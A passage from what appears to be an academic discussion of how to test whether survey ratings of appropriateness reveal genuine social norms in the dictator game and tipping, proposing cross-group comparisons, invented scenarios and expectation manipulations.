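| Compare groups whose sharing customs others have already recorded | Ratings differ as the records imply | Ratings are similar, or differ in unrelated ways |
| Tell people that their group's behaviour and opinions have changed | Many change what they do | Few change what they do |

The comparison between groups already has some support in the case of tipping, an established custom, because Krupka and colleagues found that ratings of tips varied by country. To make the same comparison for the dictator game, researchers would need independent records of how different groups expect people to share unexpected gains. The evidence on layout is less encouraging. König-Kersting's profile of ratings was much flatter when the actions appeared one at a time in random order, though the respondents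 also differed.

Bogliacino and colleagues found that the task did not show norms where none applied, so people don't agree about everything a researcher asks them to rate. A harder test would use an invented situation that has an obvious fair solution but resembles nothing in respondents' lives. If respondents agreed about it as closely as they do about the dictator game, close agreement in the dictator game would not be evidence of an existing norm.

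Unprompted criticism would show that the scale had not created the judgement, but people also criticise breaches of private moral principles. Only the last test in the table separates those principles from social norms, and Bicchieri and Xiao's results suggest that dictators would not all respond to it in the same way. A researcher could combine the first and last tests by collecting free descriptions from one group and then changing the expectations of another. If people called a selfish dictator greedy without prompting, and dictators shared less once they believed that others no longer minded, it would be hard to argue that the questionnaire had created the norm.
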